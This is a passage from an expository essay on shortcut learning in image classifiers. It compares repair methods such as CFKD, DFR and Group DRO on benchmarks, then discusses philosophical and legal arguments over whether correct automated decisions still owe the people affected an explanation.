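The most elaborate repair is counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, from Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. It has four steps:

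1. A program alters a training picture slightly, until the model changes its answer.
2. A teacher, who can be an expert or another model, judges whether the right answer has really changed.
3. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developers retrain the model on the enlarged set.

For example, a program was supposed to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one. It darkened a copyright tag instead, because the model associated dark tags with smiles. The teacher has to recognise a smile but doesn't have to know about the tag.

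### How the repairs compare

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five repairs in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the versions had only 800 training and 200 validation pictures each, and each of their smallest groups had just 8 training and 2 validation pictures.

Ordinary validation scores were misleading. In one version, a network for detecting breast cancer in tissue images scored 99% on the validation set, where most cancer images came from one hospital and most healthy ones from another. It scored 55% on a test set with groups of equal size, and only 9% on the worst group.

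The table averages the results over all nine versions. The four methods that need shortcut labels received correct ones.

| Repair | Needs shortcut labels? | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on equal groups (DFR) | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Minimising the worst group's error (Group DRO) | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Removing a direction (P-ClArC) | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
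| Penalising sensitivity to a direction (RR-ClArC) | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Retraining on counterexamples (CFKD) | No | 84.1% | 63.4% |

All five repairs helped on average. Only removing a direction raised both the group average and the worst-group score in all nine versions, though some of its gains were below one point. Each of the other four lowered at least one of these scores in at least one version. CFKD had the best group average in six of the nine versions, but in one version of the cancer task it left the group average at 75.4% and lowered the worst-group score from 42.1% to 36.2%.

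Both researchers also worked on CFKD, so this is not an independent test of that method. CFKD's scores on five of the nine versions are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the two papers count as one result for those versions. DFR's scores on one dataset differ by more than nine points between the papers, which suggests that such comparisons are unstable.

The conditions also favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and a developer who had such a network could use it instead. DFR normally uses fresh data, but here it had to reuse training pictures. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to finished models. They also mention other benchmarks on which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the repairs.

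CFKD depends heavily on its teacher and on the program that alters the pictures. When Bender and colleagues used a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than chance. Accuracy on the cancer task rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with their preferred program but fell to 48.4% with an alternative. An expert teacher would also have to judge a very large number of pictures, because the 2026 study generated four altered versions of every training and validation picture.

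Combining repairs seems to help. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested several repairs on three datasets, including chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs. Some of these repairs split the model's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the patient's sex, and penalise statistical dependence between the two. The best models combined a method of this kind with rebalancing, which repeats examples from small groups until the correlation weakens. They did better than models trained with rebalancing alone and needed a similar amount of computation. All of these methods need labels for the correlated feature.

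### When few examples lack the shortcut

A large network can memorise eight pictures, and most of the uncorrected networks in the 2026 study had perfect training accuracy even in the smallest groups. DFR often had almost nothing to correct because the network already classified all 32 of DFR's retraining pictures correctly. DFR did much better on a dataset of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 pictures from each group and raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%.

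Small groups also make it hard to choose between repaired models. If a group has only two validation pictures, a model's accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model whose true accuracy is 40% has a 16% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is about a 97% chance (1 − 0.84²⁰) that at least one gets both right. In one version of a hair-colour task, removing the shortcut's direction at the first layer gave the best validation result, but removing it at the sixth gave the best test result.

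Four of the five repairs also need shortcut labels, which developers seldom have. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with Lapuschkin and colleagues' program, which groups similar heat maps. It separated light backgrounds from dark ones almost perfectly, but it couldn't detect gender in the hair-colour task. In one small group of faces, only 20% of its labels were right. With the program's labels, the direction penalty scored 68.8% on the follicles, lower than the unrepaired network.

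If every training example contains the shortcut, CFKD is the only one of the five that still works. Some other methods can also do without labels, often by giving more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that, on the version of Waterbirds in which every background matches the type of bird, the better of two such methods raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5%, which is a real gain but still a poor result.

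### When a repair makes things worse

A model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this on UrbanCars, a collection of car pictures, and on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs.

The X-ray example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image's graininess also matches the diagnosis in 93% of cases at the training hospital and 50% elsewhere, independently of the sign and the marker. The best way to combine all three is to choose the answer that at least two of them support. This is right for 98.5% of patients at the training hospital and 70% elsewhere. If the developers remove the marker, the network follows the graininess whenever it conflicts with the sign, because graininess matches the diagnosis more often than the sign does at the training hospital. Accuracy falls to 93% there and 50% elsewhere. A developer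 who saw only the training hospital's results might take the drop as proof that the repair had worked.

Removing a direction can also damage valid features. Pahde and colleagues give the example of melanoma detection, where a network may represent the colours of a dangerous mole together with natural skin tone, so removing skin tone could remove part of the evidence for cancer. Removal can also be incomplete. Cajas and colleagues cite earlier work in which representations still clustered by an attribute after researchers had tried to remove it.

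Even a successful repair lowers accuracy where the correlation is real and stable. In the X-ray example, a network that switches from the marker to the sign does worse at the hospital that supplied its training data, so the repair raises overall accuracy only if more than one in nine future patients comes from another hospital.

The ovarian follicles are a harder case. A sound rule distinguishes resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone would correctly classify 1,235 of the 1,507 follicles in the dataset, or 82%. A rule based on size could still give wrong counts, though one could argue that a model should use size because the correlation comes from biology. The counts are used to find out whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' offspring. If a chemical changed the size of follicles without changing their stage,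 the rule would miscount them in the affected animals.

### Which check suits which fault?

Wrong thresholds, missing cases and missing variables need different checks from those used for shortcuts. A missing variable is the hardest to test for because it isn't in the input and so can't be edited. It can show up when two cases look identical to the system but have different right answers, so the system must get at least one wrong.

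| Fault | Checks that can reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong threshold**, such as a pension age of 45 instead of 60 | Changing that input step by step to see where the answer changes; test cases close to the correct threshold | Average accuracy; an outside trial with few cases near the threshold |
| **Missing cases**, such as no clean-shaven adults in the data | A dedicated test set that includes them; accuracy by group, if the test contains the group; a site where such cases are common; monitoring once they appear | A random split of the same data |
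| **Missing variable**, such as a camera that never records dates of birth | An expert's review of the list of inputs; pairs of cases with identical inputs and different right answers; accuracy by group, with the variable taken from other records | Editing features; collecting more data of the same kind |
| **Shortcut**, such as a marker on an X-ray | Editing the suspected feature; accuracy on cases where the feature points to the wrong answer; a site where the correlation is weaker; monitoring after the correlation changes | A random split of the same data; a site with the same correlation |

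## Is an explanation still owed when the outcome is right?

People look for wrong rules mostly because such rules eventually give wrong answers. But suppose a system has passed every available test and its answer in this case is correct. The patient does have pneumonia, or the applicant would have defaulted on the loan. Several philosophers argue that a doctor or a bank may then rely on the answer without being able to explain it.

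### The case for accuracy alone

Doctors relieved pain with aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They prescribe both because experience and trials show a benefit. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises London's (2019) argument that there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need. Critics of explainability have called this preference a "lethal prejudice", but *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) disputes the charge.

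Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. A patient who asked why would have received a clear and plausible explanation, but trials later showed that the theory was false.

Reliabilism supports the same conclusion. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medical AI. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses, and doctors are justified in believing its results if the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of reliability can include comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not an artefact of the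 model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement.

This is a higher standard than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test and still fail the standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. But this safeguard works only if the experts know which feature the system uses. Experts would accept a chest X-ray as a good basis for diagnosing pneumonia, and they might never learn that the network was using a marker on the film.

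Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can help. If a second program describes how the first one works, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. The warning is fair, but people can test a doubtful explanation, as researchers did when they pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car. The paper is also unclear about how much transparency matters. It presents reliabilism as not requiring transparency, but later calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

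Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a "black box problem". According to Buijsman, Krishnan considers three reasons for wanting to interpret a model. Users may need a justification for believing its output, but the model's reliability provides one. They may want to detect discrimination, but they can do that by comparing outcomes across groups. They may also need to reconcile the output with their own judgement, but Krishnan thinks they only need to know which features the model considered to do that. Buijsman thinks this is unlikely to work, because showing people the importance of each feature has done little to improve their decisions.

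The argument from accuracy gets stronger as systems improve. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. If real patients resembled the harder cases, a hospital that rejected the system for lack of an explanation would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients, which would be hard to defend to the patients concerned.

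But the argument favors an opaque model only when a hospital has no readable model that is equally accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and the readable pneumonia model that exposed the asthma rule was about as accurate as less readable ones.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable answer settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction, but each still owes the parents a reason for the choice. That reason is about how to weigh the risks, so the doctors can give it without knowing how the algorithm works.

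### A stopped clock at the right time

Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. Philosophers call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that users of a reliable machine can be in a similar position.

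Reading a clock is normally a good method, and the person who read the stopped one was unlucky in her surroundings, whereas a detector that uses the wrong feature has a method that itself depends on luck. Vandenburgh therefore adds a second comparison, the Blue Bus case. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. A court that always blamed the company on such evidence would be right about 80% of the time, but most people think it should keep looking, for instance for a witness. The company's market share has no direct connection with this crash. Vandenburgh concludes that people should stop inquiring and act only when they know, so they should act on a machine's outputs without further inquiry only if they can know that those outputs are correct.

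One popular condition for knowledge is safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. In terms of alternative situations, a person's belief B in situation w is safe if

B is true in every situation w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the person still believes B

Here d measures how much two situations differ, and ε sets how small the difference must be for them to count as close. The belief about the time is not safe, because if the person had looked at the same clock a minute later, they would still have believed it was 8:14.

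In the earlier example, the network that always follows a marker on the X-ray correctly reports that a patient is ill. It would have given the same report for a healthy patient with the same marker, so the doctor's belief was not safe. A network that used the sign in the lungs would probably have given a different answer. Researchers ran a similar test on COVID-19 X-ray models by pairing healthy lungs with the backgrounds of infected patients' images, and the models did worse.

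But the verdict depends on which alternatives count as close. Vandenburgh also suggests that an alternative is close if it is likely enough, given what the machine reported. At the training hospital in the X-ray example, the marker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases, and the sign in the lungs matches it in 90%. If errors are equally common among ill and healthy patients, 5% of the patients reported as ill by the marker network are healthy, compared with 10% for the network that uses the sign. If "likely enough" means at least 7%, doctors at this hospital can gain knowledge from the marker but not from the sign. The safety condition counts against the shortcut only if a close alternative is one in which the patient's health changes and the background stays the same. Vandenburgh accepts that no technical measure of distance yet captures the philosophical idea of closeness.

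A model can also use an irrelevant feature and still produce safe beliefs. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 as well. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and reports 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, an explanation tool could truthfully report that y contributed to the result. But the model's answer is right for every combination of x and y. An explanation that highlights an irrelevant feature is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove that the answer was right by luck.

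Even a sound reason is not always enough for knowledge. In an example by Alvin Goldman, a driver passes through an area full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He has the right belief for the right reason, but he could easily have been looking at a fake. Similarly, a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 might provide knowledge in a hospital with no SARS patients but not in one with many, even if it gives the same correct answer about the same patient.

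A reliabilist can reply that a proper measurement of reliability will reveal likely errors, and that patients need not worry about unlikely ones. According to Vandenburgh, Mishra (2021) makes this reply in *Transparent AI*, arguing that a model's reliance on odd features matters only if it makes the model unreliable in practice. A correct diagnosis also matters more to a patient than whether the doctor's belief counts as knowledge. And doctors often have to act without knowledge, as when they give antibiotics to a baby who may never develop the infection.

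The reply works for decisions under uncertainty but is less convincing for a verdict, which ends the inquiry and blames someone. It also depends on measuring reliability across the situations likely to arise, which developers rarely do. Even if Vandenburgh is right, the argument does not show that the patient should receive an explanation. A hospital could establish that a model's answers are safe by testing it on altered images, without explaining an answer to anyone.

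### What a refused applicant can ask for

Another argument concerns what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that labels a man as a dangerous criminal because of his race. The label happens to be correct, but his race does not justify it, and a judge who learned how the algorithm had reached the label should disregard it.

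Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether an AI made it, and applies only to decisions that could cause harm. Parents can reasonably ask a child why she hit her brother, but they don't need her to explain why she suddenly started dancing. A bank's fraud detector can block a card without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm the purchase. Robbins also describes a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Nobody seems to be wronged if no one can explain how it works, provided that operators stay alert to the cases it misses.

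Robbins argues that an explanation of a harmful decision is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. But someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A loan officer may be certain that defaults should count and race should not, yet be unable to say how many points to deduct for a default.

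In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues for a right based on informed self-advocacy, her term for people's ability to represent their interests to those who make decisions about them and to plan around the rules. She considers this ability especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. To protect it, people need explanations of both how the rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules. Vredenburgh argues that institutions can provide these explanations without too great a burden.

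This argument can apply even when the decision is right. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant, and both are correct that she would have defaulted. The first bank's rule counts recent defaults, and the second's relies on her postcode. She can improve her chances at the first bank by repaying her debts and waiting, but at the second she would have to move house. She needs to know each bank's rule to plan her next step, even though both refusals were correct.

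She also needs an explanation to find out whether the refusal was right. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 people and 100 of these refusals are mistakes. Telling all 10,000 that 99% of refusals are correct doesn't help the 100 identify themselves. If the bank owed an explanation only for its mistakes, people would have to prove the mistake before they could ask for the information they need to prove it. So a right to contest decisions has to cover the correct ones as well. This seems the best answer to the view that accuracy is enough, and it doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge.

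Explaining a decision can have drawbacks, especially when the decision relied on a shortcut. Many applicants who learn that a bank counts recent defaults will try to avoid defaulting, which is good for them and the bank. But if they learn that the bank relies on postcodes, some will use a relative's address, and the rule will stop working. The bank might therefore want to keep the postcode rule secret, but it would be doing so because the rule doesn't measure what matters.

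### Can a machine supply the reasons?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, takes the case for explanations seriously but doubts that machines can provide them. On Taylor's account, a useful explanation identifies a factor that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the person's purpose. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long record of borrowing. That reason is enough for an applicant who only wants to know what to change, but one who wants to know whether the decision was fair also has to ask why a long record counts. The bank might treat it as evidence of responsible borrowing, or the record might count only because wealthier people tend to have one.

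This second question is about reasons, meaning motives or justifications, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has any. Asking it for its reasons may be like asking a cloud why it rained. In complex systems, even the factors that affected the decision may be hard to find. Taylor adds that a general right to explanation would subject companies to far more scrutiny than society ever applied to bank managers, so the argument for it has to be very strong.

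Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist results, that is reason enough to act, however it works. This is sensible for regulators, who can examine thousands of decisions. It helps the applicant with no borrowing record much less, because she can't learn what to change from statistics about other people. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

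The cloud comparison also leaves out the people who chose the system. A bank decides which information to collect, what the model should predict and what counts as an acceptable error, and it can give its reasons for those choices. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret. But companies choose this secrecy, and a duty to explain could end it. The harder case is when the model uses a feature that nobody at the bank chose or knows about, such as the graininess of a scanned form. An honest explanation would then have to admit that the bank has no reason for using it.

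Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* bases the duty to explain on the use of power instead of individual planning. People must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge that use. As Buijsman describes the argument, good outcomes cannot replace this, because citizens would still have no control over their own affairs under a benevolent ruler who always decided well but never gave reasons.

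In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject a general right. They argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations sometimes serve important purposes. Their view is compatible with a narrower duty, such as one covering refusals by banks and public offices but not every automated recommendation.

### When the right answer depends on the reasons

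Measuring a decision's accuracy requires a correct answer to compare it with. A diagnosis from a scan can be checked against a later biopsy, but a disputed legal case may have no correct answer that anyone could look up. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that judges must reach the right outcome on the right rationale, and that AI judges cannot do so however accurate they become.

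In the argument's thought experiment, a "syntax monster" predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write in any given case, using only statistical patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain patterns of letters made this ruling likely. Tom wanted to know why he ought to pay, and a fact about letters cannot justify that. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on reasons why someone ought to do something.

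The monster's written ruling would contain the same legal arguments as the human judge's. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks such persuasive arguments are enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the monster did not base its decision on them, and that in many cases several outcomes could be justified afterwards. If so, an outcome is right partly because a legitimate process produced it, and the process is legitimate partly because it decides cases on reasons. This is a strong reply to proposals to score AI judges on accuracy, because in such cases there is no standard independent of the process to score them against.

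The claim that no AI could meet the standard is weaker. Ebrahimi Afrouzi assumes that any AI built with current methods decides by correlation, and that correlation cannot amount to reasoning from norms. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi also accepts that physical processes in a human judge's brain can give rise to genuine reasoning at a higher level. The thought experiment doesn't show why statistical training could never produce something similar in a machine. The steps a language model states sometimes affect its answer and sometimes don't, so this seems to be a question for experiments. Still, a court would need good evidence that a model's stated grounds were its real ones, and present methods can rarely provide it.

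### A human explanation without the machine

Buijsman tries to settle the dispute by asking what needs explaining. Those who think accuracy is enough usually cite the accuracy of the system, but the person affected receives a final decision, often from a human who has seen the system's output. For a yes-or-no question,

accuracy of final decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × c

where a is how often the system is right, f is how often the person accepts a right answer, and c is how often the person corrects a wrong one. If the system is right 90% of the time, and the person accepts 80% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, the final decisions are right 75% of the time (0.72 + 0.03). Someone who is right 80% of the time without help would do better to ignore the system. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with a system that was 86% accurate.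 They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% without it, mostly because they kept to their own answers when they disagreed with it.

Buijsman also considers what happens after the decision. An applicant who accepts all the facts may still object to the reasoning, but only if she knows what it was. Developers, too, need to know the reasoning to prevent a mistake from recurring. Over time, an institution that can find and correct its errors may do better than one that started with a more accurate system.

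This part of the argument is about outcomes, and Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better final decisions despite these problems, there is no outcome-based reason to reject it. The evidence that explanations improve decisions is also limited. Buijsman thinks that current tools mostly fail because they don't give people any real understanding of the system, and that better ones would help. That is possible, but it is not yet well established.

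Since good explanations of opaque systems are not yet available, Buijsman proposes changing what the systems do. A person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system at all. This rules out most arrangements in which the machine proposes an answer and a person approves it. Buijsman gives three examples of arrangements that would be acceptable:

- **Sepsis:** A system suggests possible diagnoses and useful tests, but does not say whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it by referring to them.
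- **Breast cancer screening:** One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently. If either of them flags it, the patient has further tests, which determine the diagnosis.
- **Health insurance:** A system pays claims that score highly enough. An employee examines the rest without any help from AI, and can explain every rejection.

### Does the human reason repair the machine's?

The insurance example is the clearest test of the proposal, because the employee never sees the machine's answer as a recommendation. Suppose the system relies on a shortcut: it pays every claim from the south of a city and sends every claim from the north to the employee. Each district submits 1,000 claims, of which 100 are invalid. The employee rejects all 100 invalid claims from the north, giving the correct reason each time. The company pays all the other claims.

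| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 900 | 900 |
| Invalid claims rejected, with a correct reason | 100 | 0 |
| Invalid claims paid | 0 | 100 |

The company has made the right decision on 95% of the claims. Every rejection is correct, and the employee can explain each one without mentioning the machine. But whether someone with an invalid claim gets paid depends entirely on where he lives. A rejected claimant from the north might ask why anyone examined his claim when his cousin's identical claim in the south was paid without review. The employee can't answer that without mentioning the machine.

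The human reason gives the claimant a sound basis for the rejection, which he can check and dispute. But it hides the rule that selected him, because anyone who audits only the rejections will find nothing wrong. In Buijsman's version, the company regularly checks the automatic payments. Those checks could reveal that a tenth of the southern claims were invalid, but they would reveal the shortcut only if someone compared the two districts.

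The other examples have similar gaps. A doctor can explain a diagnosis by citing the tests she ordered, but if the system never suggested the decisive test, she may have no wrong step to explain. In the screening example, a woman whose scan only the AI flagged may ask why she has been called back. The radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the only true answer is that the AI flagged her scan. Buijsman recognises that a false alarm can be harmful, but regards the later diagnosis as the decision that needs an explanation. A recall that leaves a woman waiting weeks for the result also seems important enough to need one.

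A human reason is much less useful when the person has already seen the machine's answer. Suppose a loan officer sees the recommendation "refuse", looks through the file and finds two recent defaults. If the officer would have approved the same file had the machine recommended approval, the defaults didn't decide the outcome. Citing them would give the applicant a false account of why the bank refused her, even though the defaults are real, and she might repay the debts and be refused again.

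A bank can test for this by giving some officers the file with the system's recommendation and others the same file without it, or with the opposite one. If the decisions follow the recommendation, the officers' stated reasons have little to do with how they decided. Asking officers to record a decision before they see the machine's answer would also help, as long as they don't then abandon it too readily, as participants did in the heart-sound study. Even when officers decide independently, their reasons support only the decisions they review. The system's rule doesn't change, and it still applies to the cases nobody reviews.

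### Are people any better at giving their reasons?

People often make a decision first and find reasons for it afterwards, sometimes without realising it. A judge may sincerely cite the law while reacting to a defendant's accent. Defenders of opaque systems ask why a machine should meet a standard that people don't. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors could take responsibility for using AI they don't fully understand, as they already do with MRI scanners.

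Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges turned out to have no real reasons either, that would be an objection to courts, not an argument for replacing judges with machines. Juries are a harder problem for this view, because they deliver verdicts in some of the most serious cases without giving reasons. One possible answer is that juries decide only what happened, while judges decide what the law requires. But on that answer, an AI could also serve as a juror, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes may not be terrible.

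Buijsman's answer is more practical. An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't perfectly describe how someone reached a decision, because other people can judge whether they agree with it. If an officer says that two recent defaults are enough for a refusal, colleagues can dispute that policy. They can also hold the officer to it. If he approves the next applicant with three defaults and a similar income, he has to find a relevant difference or admit that the defaults weren't his reason.

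The same test works on machines and is easier to repeat. A developer can run a model on the same case a thousand times in minutes, changing only the accent, which nobody could ask of a judge. A bank that uses a model therefore has less excuse than a human official for giving an untested reason. It also has more cause to test that reason, because a model's rule affects everyone who applies, while one officer's prejudice affects only the cases he handles.

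## When does the law require reasons for a correct decision?

Suppose a lender's written policy is to refuse anyone with two or more defaults in the past year. An applicant with two defaults asks for a loan, and the lender's model refuses her. The refusal follows the policy, but the model based it solely on her postcode and would also have refused a neighbour with a clean record. Courts dealt with correct decisions made on the wrong grounds long before anyone used models to make decisions, and courts differ in how they treat such decisions.

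### Courts and agencies that gave the wrong ground

In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court called it a settled rule that an appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". In 1929 a taxpayer named Gowran had received shares as a dividend and sold them back to the company for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner demanded another $5,831.67 from him because the company had redeemed the shares. A tax board rejected that reason but upheld the demand because it considered the dividend itself taxable. The Supreme Court found the board's reason wrong too, because Congress had exempted such dividends. But the shares had cost Gowran nothing, so the whole sale price was income, and the commissioner had been right to demand more tax. Since nobody had raised this third ground before the board, the Court allowed Gowran to ask for a chance to prove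 further facts.

The Court treated a government agency differently in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan only on condition that the managers give up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders exchanged theirs for shares in the new company. It relied on a rule that it thought courts already applied to people in positions of trust. The Court found that no such rule stopped managers from buying shares merely because they were managers. The Commission also defended its order by citing its experience of reorganisations. The Court accepted that this experience might have justified the order, but did not let the order stand because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it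 made the order.

The opinion explains both rules. Sending a case back to a lower court is wasteful if the appeal court can reach the same result by supplying the correct legal ground itself. But Congress had given the Commission, not the courts, the power to decide what was fair to investors. A court that upheld the order on a ground the Commission had never adopted would be making the Commission's decision for it. Courts also can't review a decision without knowing what it was based on.

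Three justices dissented, arguing that the Commission's reasons were clear enough and that the ruling would only make it use more words. Their objection had some merit, because the Commission later reached the same result with fuller reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Neither rule binds a private lender, but suppose the lender were a public agency. If its policy allows no exceptions, a court can confirm the two defaults itself, and sending the case back would be pointless. If officials may make exceptions, for instance for someone who missed payments while seriously ill, the policy permits the refusal but doesn't require it, and nobody has yet decided whether this applicant deserves an exception. So the case for insisting on the real ground is strongest where the decision involves discretion.

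### When the outcome would have been the same

In England and Wales, section 84 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 requires a court reviewing a public body's decision to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. The judge can still grant one, but only for reasons of exceptional public interest. The same test applies when someone asks for permission to bring the case, so a challenge can end before the court has fully examined the decision.

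The act's official *Commentary on Sections* gives the example of an authority that fails to tell someone about a consultation. If other people made the arguments this person would probably have made, and the authority considered those arguments properly, the decision may stand.

The government wanted to reduce delay and expense. The Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review* (2014) reports that the number of cases rose from about 4,300 in 2000 to 12,600 in 2012, and complains of challenges based on minor technicalities. *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* calls the rule morally flawed and argues that its best defence treats fair procedures too narrowly, as a means to an end.

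In practice, the rule protects fewer faulty decisions than its wording suggests. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Substantially Different?* (2026) describes the case of Hippolyte, a woman from St Lucia who applied to stay in Britain under the Windrush Scheme. The scheme covers certain long-settled families from the Commonwealth. She had travelled abroad repeatedly and did not meet the condition of continuous residence. The Home Secretary refused her without considering whether to make an exception. The first judge found this unlawful but granted no remedy because he thought the Home Secretary would very probably have refused her anyway.

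The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2025. There was no evidence of what the Home Secretary would have done, and a judge may not guess how an official would have used their discretion. As the blog notes, the evidence has to come from the decision-maker.

Like the loan applicant, Hippolyte had failed a stated criterion, but that did not settle the case. A public lender would have to prove that it would have refused this applicant because of her defaults. That would be easy to prove if officials had always refused such people. But if the model had approved applicants from other postcodes who had two defaults, those approvals would weaken the lender's case.

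### Reasons drafted by a machine

The American and English rules are both most useful when the reviewing court already knows the real ground for the decision. *Chenery* stops an agency's lawyers from inventing a better ground once the case reaches court, but it is less effective against a good ground that was in the file from the start and played no part in the decision.

Language models make such grounds easy to produce. An official could give a model the applicant's file and the word "refused", and receive a well-written letter about her two defaults. The letter would have the same date as the decision and cite the right policy, so a court that looked only at the letter would find nothing wrong.

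American courts are reluctant to look behind an agency's stated reasons, but they sometimes do. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the agency. The government had said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights, but the Court concluded from the record that this reason was contrived. A record showing that the loan refusal came before the stated reason, from a model that gave no weight to defaults, could be similar evidence against the loan letter.

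Whether an agency may use AI to draft its reasons therefore depends partly on the purpose of *Chenery*. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that the rule rests on more than distrust of agency lawyers. If its purpose is to make the body that holds the power exercise its own judgement, whether an official weighed the reasons before deciding matters more than who drafted the letter. Officials have always signed letters written by junior staff, and an AI draft seems no worse if an official reads it, checks it against the file and is willing to reject it. A letter that a program writes to fit a decision already made is different, even if everything in it is true.

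### Refusing credit in the United States

Private lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally tell an applicant that it has refused her within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

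In cases like the loan example, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in the system, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason for the refusal. It must include such a factor even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of a car's age.

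So the lender must name the postcode, and a notice that lists the defaults instead is inaccurate. But the lender doesn't have to explain why the postcode counted or in which direction. A notice listing only "place of residence" could satisfy the rule and still leave the applicant wondering whether she hadn't lived there long enough.

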